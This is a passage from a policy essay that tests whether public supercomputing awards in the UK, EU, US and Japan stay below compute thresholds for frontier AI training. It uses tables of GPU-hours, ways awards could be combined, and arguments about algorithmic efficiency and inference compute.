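Most of these machines could reach the EU's threshold within about three months. At the 32% utilisation of the main Apertus run, Isambard-AI would take 67 days and ABCI 3.0 would take 60. At 21%, they would take about 100 and 90 days.

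Only JUPITER among them could practically reach California's threshold. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can do the same work in less time. In nine months, Isambard-AI would reach about 5 x 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold.

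The best reply to this objection is that a run using the whole machine would displace every other user. No Gateway, Rapid Access or open access project could run on Isambard-AI for 54 days. The UK government promises users whose projects it pauses as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, so everyone with an active project would hear about the pause. A whole-machine run on ABCI would also displace all its other users.

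The reply is convincing for a run that takes the whole machine, but much less so for one that takes part of it. A quarter of Isambard-AI would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven months, and other users might notice only longer queues. Half of JUPITER would take 24 days. A new machine may also have no outside users to displace in the weeks before it opens. Award letters don't cover an operator's own runs, so an inspector who wants to rule one out has to check the logs of which jobs ran on which servers.

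### Do awards lie below the threshold?

That depends on the threshold for frontier training. Proposals for a treaty threshold differ by up to a factor of 10,000. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Bilge proposes 10^23, Trager and others suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25. The next table compares these proposals and the legal thresholds with public awards at the standard rate.

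| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-class GPU-hours | Who uses or proposes it | Public awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 700 | Miotti and Wasil | Every ceiling on a UK or EuroHPC AI route is higher |
| 10^22 | 7,000 | MIRI draft (monitoring) | The UK's Gateway ceiling is higher; EuroHPC's Playground is lower |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | Commission guidelines; Bilge | The UK's Innovator ceiling is higher; EuroHPC's Fast Lane is lower |
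| 10^24 | 700,000 | MIRI draft (ban); Trager and others | Several ceilings in the UK and EuroHPC are higher |
| 10^25 | 7 million | EU AI Act; PauseAI | No AI-route ceiling is higher, but a few special awards are |
| 10^26 | 70 million | California; New York | No award is higher |

The premise that awards are small is false at a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because the UK's AI for Science and open access calls both allowed awards above it, as does EuroHPC's Large Scale route.

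Awards from the ordinary AI routes are too small to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the special awards may not be. EuroLingua-GPT's award could reach it only if the project averaged at least 32% utilisation over all its hours, including tests and failures. Repeating the Apertus run would take as many hours as that award provides, and the run used a third less compute than the threshold. EuroLingua-GPT's award would therefore probably fall short in practice, but an inspector couldn't assume so.

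Every award in the earlier sections falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The largest single award is EUROPA's prize on the most generous reading of "2.5%", which comes to 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. Even if the consortium ran JUPITER's chips at their full 8-bit speed without a break, it would not reach 10^26.

A defender of the argument could reply that the lowest thresholds were not meant to mark the frontier. MIRI chose 10^24 as a precaution, and Miotti and Wasil's figure is so low that the NAIRR teaching example, for one class of 150 students, would use two-thirds of it. A project that passes one of these thresholds may need a permit under the proposed treaty even if its model is far from the most advanced.

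That seems right to me, but the argument must use the same threshold in both premises. Raising the threshold makes it easier to show that awards lie below it but harder to show that nothing below it is frontier training. Epoch AI's survey of large models, which appears to stop in mid-2025, gives numerical estimates for 25 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all below it, and each was among the strongest models in the world when its developer released it. Someone who uses California's threshold to argue that the public programs support no frontier training would have to say that none of those three was a frontier model.

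### Does each model come from one award?

Projects often train many models on one award, as in the NAIRR sample request with its 200 runs. The argument still holds in these cases because each model uses less compute than the award provides. It can fail when a team combines several sources of compute to train one model, since that model may use more compute than the award provides.

The programs' rules allow organisations to combine awards in most cases. The UK government set no limit on the number of applications from one organisation in its open access call, but a small company had to choose between that call and the Sovereign AI offer. This is the clearest restriction on combining awards in any of the four programs. NAIRR applicants may have several active projects at once. ABCI groups renew their registration each year and can apply for more points when the operator is issuing them. EuroHPC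 JU's FAQ on the AI Factories sets no limit on repeat or parallel awards.

The table shows roughly how many maximum-size awards a team would have to combine to reach each threshold, assuming 40% utilisation on H100-class chips.

| Award | For 10^24 FLOP | For 10^25 FLOP | For 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway (10,000 GPU-hours) | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane (50,000) | 14 | 140 | 1,400 |
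| UK open access call (1.4 million) | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, MareNostrum 5 at the monthly limit (4.07 million) | 1 | 2 | 17 |

Nobody could plausibly collect 140 Fast Lane awards for one model. Winning two Large Scale awards in consecutive years is more plausible, and would be enough to reach the EU's threshold.

In the UK call, one organisation would have needed five maximum awards to reach a frontier training threshold, which would have taken most of the budget. It would have been very unlikely to win that many, because applicants review each other's proposals, up to five each, and UKRI splits the budget among separate review pools. One university could still win two or three large awards for different departments, but the departments would have to cooperate to train one model with them.

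Teams do combine awards, as Tilde did with its prize and the two awards that followed it.

A team can easily move a model between machines if it trains on them one after another. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which a research network can transfer in hours or less. Continuing training requires moving some additional data, but not enough to be an obstacle. Training on two machines at once is harder, because the connection between them is far slower than the connections inside either one. The slower connection may matter less for some later stages of training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between devices.

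A team can also add private compute. A company with 4.07 million GPU-hours from EuroHPC would need about 3 million more to reach 10^25 FLOP. At Granted's estimate of about $3 per GPU-hour, it could rent them for around $9 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Domyn already has its own cluster. Even accurate award records would omit the part of the training done on private compute.

Starting from an openly released model saves even more compute. Meta used about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. One percent of Llama's total is about 270,000 H100-class GPU-hours, less than the ceiling on EuroHPC's AI for Science route. A university group with the maximum award could therefore end up with a model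 whose total training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold.

Whether the public paid for frontier training in that case depends partly on how the term is defined. Meta paid for the expensive part, and the group would not become the provider under the EU's one-third rule. Epoch AI leaves fine-tuned versions of Llama out of its count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But an inspector can learn little about what the model can do from the size of the award.

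The best reply is that published project lists let reviewers see when one team holds several awards. The NAIRR pilot and ABCI both publish lists that anyone can search. EuroHPC users must acknowledge the computing time in their publications, so a paper about a model should show which machines its developers used. In the UK, companies must declare their subsidy history, which gives officials another way to connect awards.

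These lists are good for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but they can't prove that there are none. Award sizes are missing or hard to compare, and partners in a consortium may apply under their own names. None of the lists includes private compute or the model a team started from. The AI Act instead requires the provider to add up the cumulative compute. Only the provider knows all the sources, so an award record is most useful for checking whether the provider left any out.

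### Can training below the threshold be frontier training?

In discussions of thresholds, "frontier" can mean either the most advanced models at a given time or models with abilities dangerous enough to need special rules, and people don't always separate the two meanings. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may now be far behind the leaders and still have the abilities that worried regulators then.

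The arguments for compute thresholds are mostly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that a compute total is objective and lets governments act before anyone can test the finished model. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews both sides of the debate and concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't be the only part of a governance regime.

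None of these defences supports the fourth premise. Regulators use an initial filter to decide which models to examine first, but a model that the filter doesn't flag may still need examination.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Only one of the criteria for doing so concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

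*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, even though its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. This is contestable, because ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks. But the largest award in the UK's open access call could supply twice ESM3's training compute, and that call listed engineering biology and medical research among its priorities. An award of ordinary size may be enough to train a biological model that a regulator would want to know about.

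Critics also question the general link between compute and risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. More efficient algorithms and the growing share of compute that developers use after pre-training both support her view.

### Better algorithms

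Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The wide range suggests that this rate is hard to measure. But even at the low end, a project with a public award would need only a third as much compute to reach the same level of ability a year later.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years a developer could match GPT-4 with about 7.8 x 10^23 FLOP, or 550,000 H100-class GPU-hours. This is almost exactly the amount that the smallest project in ABCI's 2026 frontier program receives. If the requirement fell by a factor of 60 each year, the developer would need only about 70 GPU-hours, which is implausibly few. The higher rate can't have lasted three years, or it doesn't apply to everything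 GPT-4 could do.

Epoch AI's work on estimating compute from test scores gives more direct evidence. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's results on standard tests. It checked this method on models with known totals and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but its scores implied 1.5 x 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 x 10^24, and its scores implied 4.6 times as much. Llama 3 405B's scores, by contrast, implied less compute than Meta used. So compute predicts test scores fairly well over several orders of magnitude, but poorly for models within a factor of two or three of a threshold.

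DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues considered near-frontier models in late 2025, both took less compute than the stated maximum for one company on MareNostrum 5.

Developers with the most compute can use better algorithms too, so more efficient training improves the leading models as well as those behind them. A public project that matches GPT-4 in 2026 is still years behind the leaders. This answers the objection if "frontier" means the most advanced models, but not if it means a fixed level of danger. Barnett concludes that a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger must keep lowering the threshold.

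The other reply is that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress as well, because researchers need compute to develop and test their ideas (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). I find this less reassuring for public programs than for export controls. Some innovations require large training runs, but others come out of many small experiments, the kind of work that public awards support. A university group could reduce the compute everyone needs for frontier training without training a large model itself.

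MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research for this reason, although *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes verifying such a ban as one of the plan's weak points.

### Compute after pre-training

GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI focused on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, because it got better returns there. It could not yet scale post-training to the size of GPT-4.5's whole run, so total training compute fell. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

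Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame less refined algorithms. Among the leading models, then, those trained with the most compute are not always the most capable.

Post-training is still training, and the EU's cumulative total includes it. No threshold now in law counts inference, the compute needed to run a finished model. Current reasoning models use inference to improve their answers, by working on a problem for longer or trying several solutions. Ansari suggests that 10^24 FLOP of training with heavy inference might achieve what would otherwise take 10^26, but he offers this as an illustration, without a measurement.

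*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining training and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 100 times the usual inference compute would score the same as one trained with 10^26 FLOP and run with the usual amount. The result depends on the weights, and the paper calls the formula imperfect. Still, if something like it is right, a model within the UK's open access ceiling could perform like one at California's threshold for a user willing to pay for the inference.

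Inference needs chips as well. Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities appear only with very large amounts of inference, a developer would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring under MIRI's proposal. A public award could supply some of that inference, and an inspector looking for training runs would have no reason to flag it.

I think the fourth premise is the weakest. Compute is a reasonable guide to which developers lead the field, and those developers are far ahead of public projects, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model below the threshold is safe to ignore.

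### How far public awards are from the largest runs

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about 350 million H100-class GPU-hours at the standard rate. The table compares this with what public awards and machines can supply.

| Source of compute | FLOP at 40% | Grok 4 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway ceiling | 1.4 x 10^22 | 35,000 |
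| EuroHPC Fast Lane ceiling | 7.1 x 10^22 | 7,000 |
| ABCI frontier program, smallest project | 7.9 x 10^23 | 630 |
| UK open access ceiling | 2.0 x 10^24 | 250 |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, stated maximum | 6.6 x 10^24 | 76 |
| EuroLingua-GPT award | 1.25 x 10^25 | 40 |
| EUROPA prize, most generous reading | 1.7 x 10^25 | 30 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.8 x 10^25 | 7 |
| All of JUPITER for a year | 3.0 x 10^26 | 1.7 |

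Outsiders can only estimate the compute used in these runs. Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok-3, about 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, on the training time, the hardware and statements from xAI. Its estimates for other leading models are rougher. An error of a factor of two or three would not change the comparison for any award in the table, but it could matter for JUPITER, the only public machine here that could approach a run of this size.

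Grok 4 may also no longer be the model trained with the most compute. It dates from 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many developers have stopped publishing enough detail for an estimate. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continued. One of its researchers told the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

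Companies are building data centers on that scale. In November 2026, the largest one known to Epoch AI had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A training run using all of it at 40% utilisation would pass the EU's threshold in under five hours and California's in about two days.

Public programs are also buying faster chips, but not nearly fast enough to keep pace with the largest training runs. ABCI's upgrade between 2021 and 2024 increased the compute in each GPU-hour about 3.2 times, while the largest runs, growing fivefold a year, became about 125 times bigger. A Japanese research group whose allowance of GPU-hours stayed the same therefore fell about 40 times further behind the frontier, even though it could now train a much better model.
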